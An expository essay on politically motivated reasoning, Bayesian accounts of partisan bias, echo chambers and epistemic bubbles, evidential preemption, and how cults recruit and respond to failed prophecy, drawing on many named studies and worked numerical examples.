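Stagnaro and colleagues designed their test to meet that objection. They used a panel recruited to represent the whole country, and one of the original authors agreed that it was representative enough. The 2,355 participants saw the original numbers applied to gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

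Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. But being more numerate improved their accuracy by almost exactly the same amount either way. On gun control, the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while the more numerate half were only 2 points more accurate. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference between the two halves could be due to chance.

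Two other studies count against the original claim. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 Americans similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, had 504 people in Britain rate news messages. Participants favoured messages that suited their politics, but those more inclined to stop and think probably did so slightly less.

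So the most striking part of the claim, that better reasoners are more partisan, has not held up as a general rule. The 9.3-point effect is harder to dismiss, because it fell only to 8.1 points when Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for the beliefs about the policy that participants had reported beforehand. However, one survey answer may not capture everything a person already believes about guns or taxes.

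### How Bayes' rule can look like bias

People clearly favour information that suits their side, but researchers disagree about why. In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) combined the results of experiments and found an average correlation of 0.245 between how well information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it. The correlation was about the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

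Suppose Ruth and Tom both think a gun ban has a 50% chance of reducing crime. A university team then reports that a ban reduced crime. Ruth thinks the team would report this 80% of the time if bans work and 20% of the time if they don't. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so she moves from 50% to 80%. Tom thinks the team favours gun control and would report this 90% of the time if bans work and 75% of the time if they don't. His ratio is 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, so he moves only to 55%. Both followed Bayes' rule. If Ruth is a Democrat and Tom a Republican, an experimenter might conclude that Tom was protecting his identity, when he only trusted the team less.

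Differences can also arise when people trust a study equally. Suppose Ruth and Tom now agree that there is a 50% chance the study is sound, in which case it is right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. This time they disagree about gun bans:

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Bans reduce crime, before the study | 80% | 20% |
| The study is sound, before its result | 50% | 50% |
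| The study is sound, after its result | 60% | 34% |
| Bans reduce crime, after the study | 90% | 37% |

By Ruth's estimate, a sound study had a 74% chance of giving this result (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), compared with 50% for a worthless one, so the result makes her think better of the study. By Tom's estimate, a sound study had only a 26% chance of giving it, so he thinks worse of the study. They disagree about its quality only because they already disagreed about gun bans, but the result makes both of them more favourable to bans.

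Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that this problem undermines many of the standard experiments. Researchers randomly vary whether a result suits a participant's party, but a result that suits the party usually also fits what the participant already believed, so random assignment can't separate the two.

*Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same researchers, compared people's updated beliefs with those Bayes' rule required. People who thought more analytically came closer to the rule, which is further evidence against motivated numeracy.

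People can sensibly consider a source's politics when deciding how much to trust it. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* describes two studies in which people's judgements followed the general pattern a Bayesian calculation predicted. Sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own political leaning. Tom should therefore take more notice if a gun-rights group reports that a ban reduced crime, because the group would be unlikely to say this if the ban hadn't worked.

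The wish to belong may still matter. Tom may distrust the university because his friends do, or because trusting it would be awkward. If so, a belief that follows correctly from that distrust is still partly a product of his group. We can use Bayes' rule to check whether he updated correctly on the evidence, but not whether he had good reason for his initial distrust.

If people reject evidence because they distrust its source, feedback on which sources are accurate should help. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports that partisans at first gave too much weight to their own side, but learned to trust credible sources from either party once they could see who had been right. They learned less well when a source's reliability was more uncertain. Voters rarely get such clear feedback because they can't observe, for example, how much crime there would have been over a decade without a ban.

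### Looking for a motive

Researchers can test for a motive by giving people a message that should not change their trust in its source. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe such an experiment by the economist Michael Thaler. Suppose someone thinks the crime rate is equally likely to be above or below some figure, and a source tells her that it is above. From her point of view, an honest source and a dishonest one each had a 50% chance of sending that message, so it is no evidence about the source's honesty. Participants still tended to trust messages that supported the answer they preferred, which is good evidence of a motive.

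Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, instead gave people new identities, so that the groups would not differ in what they already knew. Participants took a fake personality test that supposedly placed them in Team Spain or Team Greece, but the researchers assigned teams at random and left some people without one (Association for Psychological Science, *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*). Participants then judged statements such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Across two experiments with 1,411 people, they accepted statements that favoured their team more readily than statements that didn't.

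The teams did not differ in prior knowledge, so such differences can't explain the result. Nobody on Team Spain could have lost a friend by praising Greece, so the result is better evidence that people want to think well of their own side than that they fear losing their place in it. Participants may also have been cheering for their team, or doing what they thought the researchers wanted, as critics suspected of Tajfel's teenagers.

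Little and Nunnari's own method uses the order in which people receive information. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, and multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of information should not affect a person's final belief. But if party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, learning a party's position before the arguments should have more effect than learning it after them.

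They tested this with real American ballot proposals. An endorsement from a participant's own party changed voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour did, but it had no more effect when it came before the arguments rather than after them, so participants seem to have treated it as one more piece of information. They were also no better at remembering arguments that agreed with their party.

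In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party endorsements and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari infer that arguing causes more motivated reasoning than partisanship does. They suggest, more speculatively, that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters.

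This is a good test of whether party labels generally distort thinking, but not a very hard test of Kahan's hypothesis. On Kahan's account, people have little reason to protect their identity until a position becomes a sign of loyalty. Little and Nunnari chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties, so positions on them probably weren't signs of loyalty.

Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) conclude in a review that partisans reliably favour their own side, but that researchers still disagree about why they do so and whether it is rational. Williams (2025) defends a motivational explanation in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, but accepts much of the criticism of it. Williams argues that the usual replies to that criticism fail, and that progress requires a better theory of how attachment to a group leads to motivated reasoning.

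### Paying for honest answers

All these experiments rely on what people tell researchers, and partisans may answer a survey to support their side rather than to report what they believe. *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making* gives the example of a Democrat who, when asked how many Republicans are vaccinated, deliberately gives a lower figure than she believes. When researchers pay for accurate answers, people who do this can expect to earn less.

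John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked people factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. In one experiment, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. Many people who had given partisan answers apparently knew they were guessing.

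Markus Prior and colleagues (2015) found that payments also narrowed partisan gaps in answers about the state of the economy, as did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. The appeal offered no money, so some participants must already have been able to answer more accurately but had not seen the question as a request for accuracy.

The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because it may reflect sincere disagreement or payments too small to stop everyone from cheering for their side. Payments can also hide sincere disagreement, because they reward the answer researchers consider correct. Someone who thinks the government falsifies unemployment figures can collect the money by repeating the official figure without believing it.

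Later results suggest that cheering is real but limited. In 2017 Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and Donald Trump's, and asked which had more people. About 15% of Trump voters chose the visibly emptier one, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Hardly anyone could sincerely make that mistake, but most Trump voters did not give the loyal answer. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) let people look up information before answering. Even when paid for correct answers, participants preferred sources that suited their side, and a substantial gap remained between the two parties' answers.

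### When arguments change minds

If people mainly wanted to protect their identity, unwelcome evidence should have little effect on their beliefs or even strengthen them. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" among some conservatives who, after reading a correction, became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not produce the effect.

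In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock uses many randomised experiments to argue that people on different sides usually move in the same direction when given the same information. They remain far apart because they started far apart. Ruth and Tom moved in the same direction in the second example, where the study multiplied each person's odds by 2.33 although they disagreed about its quality. Most of the shifts Coppock reports are small, and they partly fade with time.

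Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested whether loyalty to a leader blocks persuasion. They gave 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions influenced participants, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not participants were told their leader disagreed.

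Counterevidence can weaken even belief in conspiracy theories, which should be harder to change because believers often have elaborate evidence and expect experts to lie. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A chatbot then responded to those reasons in a three-round written conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. It occurred even among people who considered the theory important to their identity.

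Earlier attempts may have done worse because a general pamphlet about the moon landing can't address the particular photograph that convinced a reader. In a follow-up, Costello and colleagues found that the chatbot lost its effect when they stopped it from using facts and evidence. In another experiment, belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on people believing that a machine is impartial.

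However, the conversations were private, which removed most of the social risk of changing one's mind. People who give up a theory in private may still profess it among friends who believe it, and those friends may persuade them to believe it again. Many participants also still believed the theory after the average drop of 20%, though less firmly.

People can also be persuaded away from the truth. In experiments published in 2026, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbot was about as effective at increasing belief in the theories as at reducing it. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at increasing belief.

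## What is an echo chamber, and can distrust of outsiders be reasonable?

The chatbot in Costello's experiments could weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory only if they accepted some of the facts it gave them. Someone who has learned to see outside sources as liars has little reason to accept such facts, however well supported they are. The philosopher Nguyen (2018) argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that people often confuse this distrust with the simpler problem of never hearing from outsiders.

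An epistemic bubble is a social structure in which outside voices are missing. Bubbles often form by accident. Nguyen gets much of his news from Facebook friends, whom he chose because he likes them. If they were all professors of aesthetics, they might tell him about every new opera but not that his country was sliding into fascism, even if everything they said was true.

Bubbles can also make people overconfident. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks trusted advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement is almost no evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached that view independently, because he would not have picked them otherwise.

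An echo chamber is a social structure in which members hear outsiders but have already learned to discredit them. By Nguyen's definition, members trust one another much more than they trust outsiders, and they must accept certain core beliefs to belong, including reasons for that difference in trust. Members may read opposing newspapers every day and still be in an echo chamber.

Nguyen adapted this definition from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who study political communication. In *Echo Chamber* (2008), they examined American conservative media, especially the radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh constantly attacked the "mainstream media", gave familiar words new meanings that only regular listeners would understand, and explained opposing views in ways that made the people who held them look dishonest. Jamieson and Cappella concluded that his listeners' beliefs could survive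 frequent contact with contrary opinions.

Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Someone in a bubble has no particular reason to dismiss an outsider, so hearing from one may be enough to correct a mistake. In an echo chamber, the same contact may have no effect or may strengthen the belief. When the gunman who went to the Washington pizzeria found no captive children, members of the online forum where the rumour had spread decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of the conspiracy.

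### How a warning can disarm criticism

A leader can prepare followers for criticism by predicting it, a tactic the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), he describes a speaker who makes a claim, warns listeners that they will later meet evidence against it, and tells them that this evidence is misleading or already taken into account.

Suppose a follower is 70% confident in her leader's claim, which is odds of 7 to 3, and then hears an outsider deny it. What she should conclude depends on when she thinks outsiders would deny it:

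| What she believes about outsiders | Chance of a denial if the claim is true | Chance of a denial if the claim is false | Her confidence after the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are honest and fairly well informed | 20% | 80% | 37% |
| They would deny it either way | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| They usually ignore the group unless it has found them out | 90% | 45% | 82% |

In the first row, a denial is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so her odds fall from 7:3 to 7:12. In the second, the denial is not evidence either way. In the third, it is evidence for the claim, which is how Nguyen thinks exposure to outside views can strengthen an echo chamber. Any mistake she makes is in her beliefs about outsiders.

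A conspiracy theory can also lead a follower to count many critics as one. If three honest outsiders independently denied the claim, her confidence should fall to about 4%. But if she thinks one person told all three what to say, it should fall only to 37%. Nguyen points out that this is the reverse of the mistake people make in bubbles, where they treat friends who repeat the same source as independent witnesses.

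In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) objects that predicting disagreement should not protect a claim, because the prediction is itself evidence of disagreement. Suppose the leader warns the follower that a geologist will deny the leader's claim, and she has no reason to doubt the geologist. If she believes the warning, she already knows what the geologist will say, so her confidence in the claim should fall to 37% at once. She will then have no reason to change her mind when the geologist speaks, but only because she has already taken the denial into account.

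The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised a related objection. In his example, two equally good experts are each ready to warn you about the other, and a coin toss decides which one you meet first. If the first warning made it rational to ignore the second expert, your belief would depend on the coin toss. Begby accepts that the warning doesn't justify ignoring the second expert in this case. He thinks such a warning does justify ignoring a critic when the listener has good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the critic. Butzer replies that even then the listener should become a little less confident on hearing that a critic exists.

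Butzer is right that a mere prediction of disagreement adds little. But he deliberately leaves aside warnings that attack the critic's honesty or competence, and echo chambers depend mostly on those. It can be reasonable to accept such a warning. A doctor may tell parents that a website they are likely to find is run by a man who sells a fake cure, and they would be foolish to ignore the warning when they read the site. Begby also says that some preemption helps people who cannot assess complicated evidence themselves. The cult leader's warning has the same form as the doctor's, so a listener has to ask what reason she already had for trusting the speaker.

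### Trusting one's own side

People often trust members of their own party more than others, and some philosophers think this can be reasonable. Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argues that a good thinker can show some partisanship in deciding whose word to accept. Napolitano explains the argument in *Echo Chambers*. If someone agrees with me about many moral and political questions, then as far as I can tell they have got those questions right, so I have some reason to think well of their judgement. The philosopher Neil Levy adds that people who share my values have less reason to deceive me.

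Agreement can build trust quickly. Suppose Nadia has opinions on four unrelated questions and is 80% sure of each. She meets a stranger who has a 50% chance of being well informed, in which case he is right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance of guessing. A well-informed stranger would agree with her on any one question with probability 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a guesser with probability 0.5. If the stranger agrees with her on all four, the probability that he is well informed rises from 50% to 83%. If he disagrees on all four, it falls to 7%.

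This reasoning fails if Nadia took all four opinions from her party. The stranger's agreement may then show only that he listens to the same party, and she has counted one piece of evidence four times. Shared values may also help her find someone who will judge a welfare policy by what she cares about, but they don't help much in finding someone who knows how quickly sea ice is melting.

Begby (2022) goes further in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, arguing that if opponents seem wrong often enough, a person may reasonably treat their disagreement as a sign that she is right. He thinks joining an echo chamber can be her best defence where questions of fact and value are mixed together and many people are trying to mislead her. Public debate may get worse if everyone does this, but one person who trusts her opponents more will hardly improve it and may be deceived. He claims only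 that this can be reasonable, and accepts that many people in echo chambers may be there because of bias or a wish for approval.

### Is the structure the problem?

Jennifer Lackey argues in *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* (2021) that there is nothing wrong with echo chambers as such. Her example is the complaint that Donald Trump lived in one because he watched only Fox News and similar channels. Lackey thinks the problem was that these sources were unreliable, not that there were few of them. A person who relied on one excellent source would be better informed than someone who split their time between that source and several bad ones.

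This seems right about what makes beliefs accurate, but it doesn't much help a viewer who wants to know whether her source is reliable. In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, Worsnip argues that people should follow news from different political sides. As Napolitano reports his argument, even trustworthy journalists are prone to bias, especially in which stories they leave out. A reader may notice a missing story by reading a second newspaper, but not by reading the first one more carefully.

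Other critics hold that even a reliable echo chamber harms its members. In *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022), Sheeks argues that bubbles and echo chambers are always a problem and that people should try to escape them. Christopher Ranalli and Finlay Malcom argue that members who hold true beliefs still miss the chance to find better and more varied reasons for those beliefs. This loss may be worth accepting. A parent who trusts her doctor about vaccines may understand less than one who has studied the arguments against them, but she is also less likely to be misled by a bad argument.

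David Coady would drop the terms "echo chamber" and "filter bubble". He argues that we can say everything we want without them, and that they tend to narrow public debate. In *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham (2025) object that the definitions cover almost every group a person belongs to. A medical school might qualify, because its members trust one another more than they trust homeopaths, and students are unlikely to graduate without accepting beliefs that justify that difference in trust.

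Nguyen could answer that doctors distrust homeopaths because of the evidence about their remedies, whereas people in an echo chamber discredit outsiders simply for being outsiders. But he would be conceding much to Lackey, because we then couldn't identify a harmful echo chamber just by observing whom its members trust. We would also have to ask whether the outsiders deserve the distrust. Nguyen himself says that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise to power would have done well to distrust most of the people around him.

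### How small biases become large differences in trust

O'Connor and Weatherall programmed the agents in their simulations to distrust agents with different beliefs. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how such distrust could develop among people who have only a slight bias and otherwise reason well.

The people in their model follow a series of questions in the news, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. They never find out the true answers, so they can only compare what each source reports with their own rough reasoning and trust the sources that match it more closely. They know their reasoning is unreliable but wrongly assume it doesn't lean towards either side.

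Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy and bias as correlations, where 1 means that two things match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Let *a* be how closely a person's own reasoning follows the truth, and *b* how far it leans towards their own side's position. If people know *a* and try the sources one at a time, it follows that

trust in a source = its true accuracy + (b/a) × its slant towards one's own side

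Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.05, so that the person's reasoning is a poor guide to the truth and has a very small bias. The slant of each source then counts for half as much as its accuracy:

| Source | True accuracy | Slant towards the person's side | The person's trust | An opponent's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The person's own side | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
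| The other side | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each person ends up trusting their own side's source more than the neutral one, even though their side's source is much less accurate. They also almost completely dismiss the other side's source, which is as accurate as their own side's. This result depends on how large the bias is compared with the person's own ability to find the truth. If *a* were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same bias would give trust of 0.58 and 0.42 in the two partisan sources, and both people would trust the neutral source most.

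Gentzkow and colleagues also consider a case where people see every source in every round. This can reduce disagreement, but it can also leave it unchanged or make it worse, because people still use the same biased reasoning to decide whom to believe. Seeing varied sources therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, even when nobody has taught people to distrust the other side.

The model is most relevant to questions whose answers people seldom learn. People who check weather forecasts soon discover which forecaster is better, whatever their own politics. The model also assumes that people never seriously suspect themselves of more than a small bias. Someone who did would have a reason to trust the neutral source again.

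### How common are bubbles and echo chambers?

Most people's news is more mixed than the popular account of bubbles suggests. *Avoiding the Echo Chamber about Echo Chambers* (Guess, Nyhan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on American news habits and concluded that at most a minority of people have such closed media diets. According to Reason, an American magazine that summarised the review, the most popular partisan cable programmes drew two to three million viewers, while about 24 million people watched the nightly news on the three main broadcast networks. In experiments, people do prefer political news they agree with, and they report more one-sided habits than tracking of their behaviour shows.

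More recent tracking research suggests that extreme sources also have limited reach. In *Correlations between Media Diets and Partisan Beliefs*, Snurb (2025) reports on a talk by the political scientist Ana Sofia Cardenal, whose project found that visits to fringe websites were fairly rare.

Social media feeds are more one-sided. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, analysed data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in 2020. For the median user, about half of the content in their feed came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about 15% from sources on the other side. But only a small part of this material was about politics or news.

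Researchers also reach different answers because they measure different things. David Hartmann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 studies and found that studies mapping who is connected to whom online often support the idea of echo chambers, while studies surveying people about all the media they use tend not to. Someone may discuss politics only with allies on one website and still watch the same evening news as everyone else.

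Nguyen objects that evidence about what people see can only help identify bubbles. To find echo chambers, researchers need to know whom people trust and why. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 75% of conservative Republicans said they trusted news from Fox, while 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it. This gap could reflect Fox's actual record, small biases of the kind in the model, or years of listening to attacks on rival media. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people are in echo chambers as Nguyen defines them.

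### What happens when people hear the other side

If Nguyen is right, exposure to the other side should help people in bubbles but do little for people in echo chambers. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but this could have been due to chance.

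The Republican result fits the idea that exposure can strengthen an echo chamber, but Bail and colleagues did not test whether distrust caused it. The messages came from prominent partisans, who often write to please their own supporters. A Republican who reads these messages for a month may be reacting to insults more than to evidence.

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got a different result with regular viewers of Fox News, one of the outlets Jamieson and Cappella had studied. In September 2020 they offered a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. Compared with other Fox viewers, these people became 5 percentage points more likely to believe that some people suffer from long Covid, and 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won the election. They also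 became less confident that Fox would report it if Trump did something wrong.

Many Fox viewers distrusted CNN and still learned something from watching hours of it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that mere exposure has no effect in an echo chamber. One could reply that these viewers were only in a bubble, or that the most distrustful ones would never have agreed to watch CNN. But if we classify every group that responds to evidence as a bubble, we can't use the distinction between bubbles and echo chambers to predict who will respond. It seems more useful to treat distrust as a matter of degree.

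But most of the viewers went back to Fox when the payments ended, and two months later the effects had largely faded. Learning that their usual channel left things out was not enough to make them switch.

Nyhan and colleagues tested a smaller change in exposure on Facebook. For three months around the 2020 election, they cut like-minded content by about a third in the feeds of a random part of a sample of more than 23,000 users. This had no detectable effect on how extreme the users' political views were, how warmly they felt towards the other party, or how likely they were to believe false claims. Perhaps people's views are hard to move at the height of a campaign, or three months is too short to undo years of one-sided reading. The result still counts against the idea that like-minded feeds have a large and immediate effect. In Hobolt's experiment, by contrast, half an hour of discussion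 with fellow partisans did increase polarisation.

A feed's content about the other side may matter more than who posted it. During the 2024 American campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days. Participants felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale when the researchers moved down posts expressing hostility to that party or contempt for democracy, and colder by a similar amount when they moved such posts up. This gives some support to Nguyen's emphasis on attacks against outsiders, though people can dislike a party without distrusting everything its members say.

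### Blame and escape

Nguyen thinks someone in a bubble is usually to blame, because other sources are easy to find. He also blames an adult who gives up good sources for the comfort of an echo chamber. But he imagines a teenager whose parents, teachers and family friends have all belonged to an echo chamber since before she was born. She reasonably trusted them as a child. Now she seeks out new sources, checks whether they are reliable and rejects those that fail. Her habits are good, but she judges every source by beliefs she learned at home, so the more she investigates, the more she distrusts outsiders.

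The philosopher Quassim Cassam describes a different case, that of Oliver, who believes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Cassam blames this belief on Oliver's character, because Oliver is gullible about conspiracy websites and cynical about everyone else. Nguyen's teenager shows that a person can reach similar beliefs without those faults. Her case is more convincing if her family's beliefs are hard to check. If her parents had taught her that outsiders' food was poisonous, she would have less excuse for never noticing that outsiders eat it and stay healthy.

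The teenager's problem is partly that she met the echo chamber before the outside world. In the reverse order, the same evidence would probably have led her to reject the echo chamber. Nguyen therefore proposes a "social epistemic reboot", in which she sets aside all her beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and starts again by giving every source the same tentative trust. He takes the idea from Descartes, who tried to rebuild his knowledge after finding that he had learned many falsehoods as a child. Unlike Descartes, she could accept beliefs that aren't certain and rely on what other people tell her.

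Nguyen admits that this may be psychologically impossible and that members have little reason to try it, since their beliefs already explain everything outsiders say. It would also be risky, because someone who trusted every source equally would have no defence against the next persuasive leader she met, at least until she relearned how to tell good sources from bad ones.

Nguyen's example of someone who did something like this is Derek Black, whose father was a prominent white nationalist and who hosted a white nationalist radio show as a teenager. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, began inviting Black to his Shabbat dinners and gradually won Black's trust. Black eventually renounced white nationalism and spent years exploring the books, music and news that the movement had dismissed. Nguyen concludes that escaping an echo chamber begins with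 trusting an outsider, because facts from a distrusted source have little effect.

The dinners made Black willing to spend time with people outside the movement, but that trust was probably not enough without someone to show that the movement's claims were false. In *Rising Out of Hatred* (2018), the journalist Eli Saslow describes how another student, Allison Gornik, spent many hours going through the evidence on race with Black.

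Megan Phelps-Roper's account of leaving the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation known for picketing funerals, is similar in some ways. In *Unfollow* (2019), she describes arguing on Twitter with David Abitbol, a Jewish blogger who was friendly despite the church's attacks on Jews. He asked how the church's call to execute gay people fitted with Jesus's words about casting the first stone. She could not answer him, and later left the church. Abitbol's friendliness kept her listening, but she did not have to take an outsider's word for anything, because his argument relied on a book the church already accepted.

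We can't tell from these stories how often friendship with an outsider helps someone leave. People who leave sometimes write books about the friend who helped them, but members who had a friend outside the group and stayed rarely do. Black was also living away from home for the first time, and distance from the family may have mattered as much as the dinners.

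## How do cults hold beliefs together, and what happens when a prophecy fails?

People often call the Westboro Baptist Church a cult, but many scholars of religion avoid the word because it expresses disapproval without explaining what is wrong. Walker (2021), in *Cult Country*, notes that the word has no agreed definition. In practice, he writes, the biggest difference between a cult and a religion is whether the faith has existed long enough for people to feel comfortable with it. Some sociologists have proposed a more neutral test, in which a cult depends on a living charismatic leader and a religion relies on established rituals and doctrines. By that test, a few harmless teenagers who dabble in the occult might be a cult, and Scientology arguably stopped being one years ago.

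In this section, a cult is a small group that demands a lot of its members and is at odds with the society around it. Such a group can be harmless, and its beliefs may even be true. Many scholars use the term "new religious movement" instead, but that excludes psychotherapy groups and political sects that can make similar demands.

### Joining and leaving

In the 1970s, many parents feared that the Unification Church, a new religion from Korea, was brainwashing their children. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied its recruits for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). (Members now find "Moonie" derogatory, as she notes in *The Unification Church*.) Of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were still full-time members two years later, according to a review of the book in The Spectator (1984).

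If the church had a technique for controlling minds, it failed nine times out of ten. Those who joined still may not have chosen freely. Members never left guests alone and complimented them constantly. In Liverpool, one told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Averages can also hide differences between branches, and critics considered the church's camp at Boonville, California, unusually effective.

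Friendship seems to account for much of the recruitment. John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed an early American branch of the church in the 1960s and found that converts had usually become close to members and had few strong ties to anyone who might object. Stark and William Bainbridge later looked at Mormon missionary records. Calling on strangers produced about one convert per thousand attempts, but about half of the people who met missionaries at a Mormon friend's or relative's home converted. People who accept an invitation to meet missionaries are probably already interested, so friendship can't explain the whole difference.

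New friendships inside the group also crowd out old ones outside it. Suppose a recruit has ten close friends, two of them in the group. If she asks all ten about its teachings, eight express doubts. Two years later she has lost touch with six outsiders and made six friends inside. Eight of her ten friends now agree with the teachings, though none of these people has changed their mind. Leaving would now mean losing eight friends instead of two.

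Some groups speed this up by controlling what members hear and say. The New York Review of Books describes how the Unification Church recruited Chris Edwards at Boonville. When he phoned home, a member listened in with her ear close to his. He became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group. Groups that let members hear criticism can still teach them to distrust the critics, as echo chambers do.

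Sacrifice keeps out half-hearted people, which may be one reason demanding nineteenth-century religious communes lasted longer. It may also change how members see the group. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, some women had to read embarrassing sexual material aloud before joining a discussion group. They then heard a very dull discussion, but liked it more than did women who had an easier initiation or none. According to The Atlantic, people who work hard to get into a group look for whatever is good about it and overlook its faults. If this also happens in cults, a member who has given up a career will find it harder than a newcomer to see that the teacher is wrong.

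Groups sometimes obstruct people who try to leave. When one visitor insisted on leaving a Unification Church workshop, members did not call the taxi they had promised, and then a backpack went missing until the visitor threatened to sue. Such tricks only delay people, but a member whose home, job and friends all depend on the group has stronger reasons to stay and to avoid examining doubts that might force her to leave.

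### The flood that never came

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets were sending her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

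According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit before the date and turned away most reporters. On the night of 20 December, members removed all metal from their clothes and waited for the saucers, which did not come. Early the next morning, Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. Members who had avoided the press now telephoned it, and the book claims that those most committed to the prophecy kept their faith as strongly as before.

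Festinger explained this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's leading followers, had lost his university job for promoting her teachings. If the flood had never been coming, he had lost the job for nothing, and he would have to admit both. Winning converts could reduce the discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

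The psychologists expected this reaction only under five conditions. Believers must hold the belief with conviction and must have done something for it that is hard to undo. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and believers must recognise that events have done so. Finally, they must have support from other believers.

### What the researchers left out

Thomas Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the book's story is largely false. Kelly, an independent scholar and not the philosopher of the same name, used 1950s UFO magazines and Festinger's newly unsealed papers.

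He shows that the group was recruiting long before the flood was due. In April 1954, Martin was already receiving messages to spread the news. The book reports that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's first announcement published it, but a magazine printed it in September and a sequel in October. The researchers' own notes describe members working hard to persuade five teenage boys that they were among the few who would be saved.

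The book also interprets similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book presents this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier predicted time, she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant. The book cites that conversation as evidence of how much energy the group was putting into winning converts.

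The group broke up soon after the flood failed to arrive. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra, but Kelly checked 24 volumes of her teachings and found no defense of the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it.

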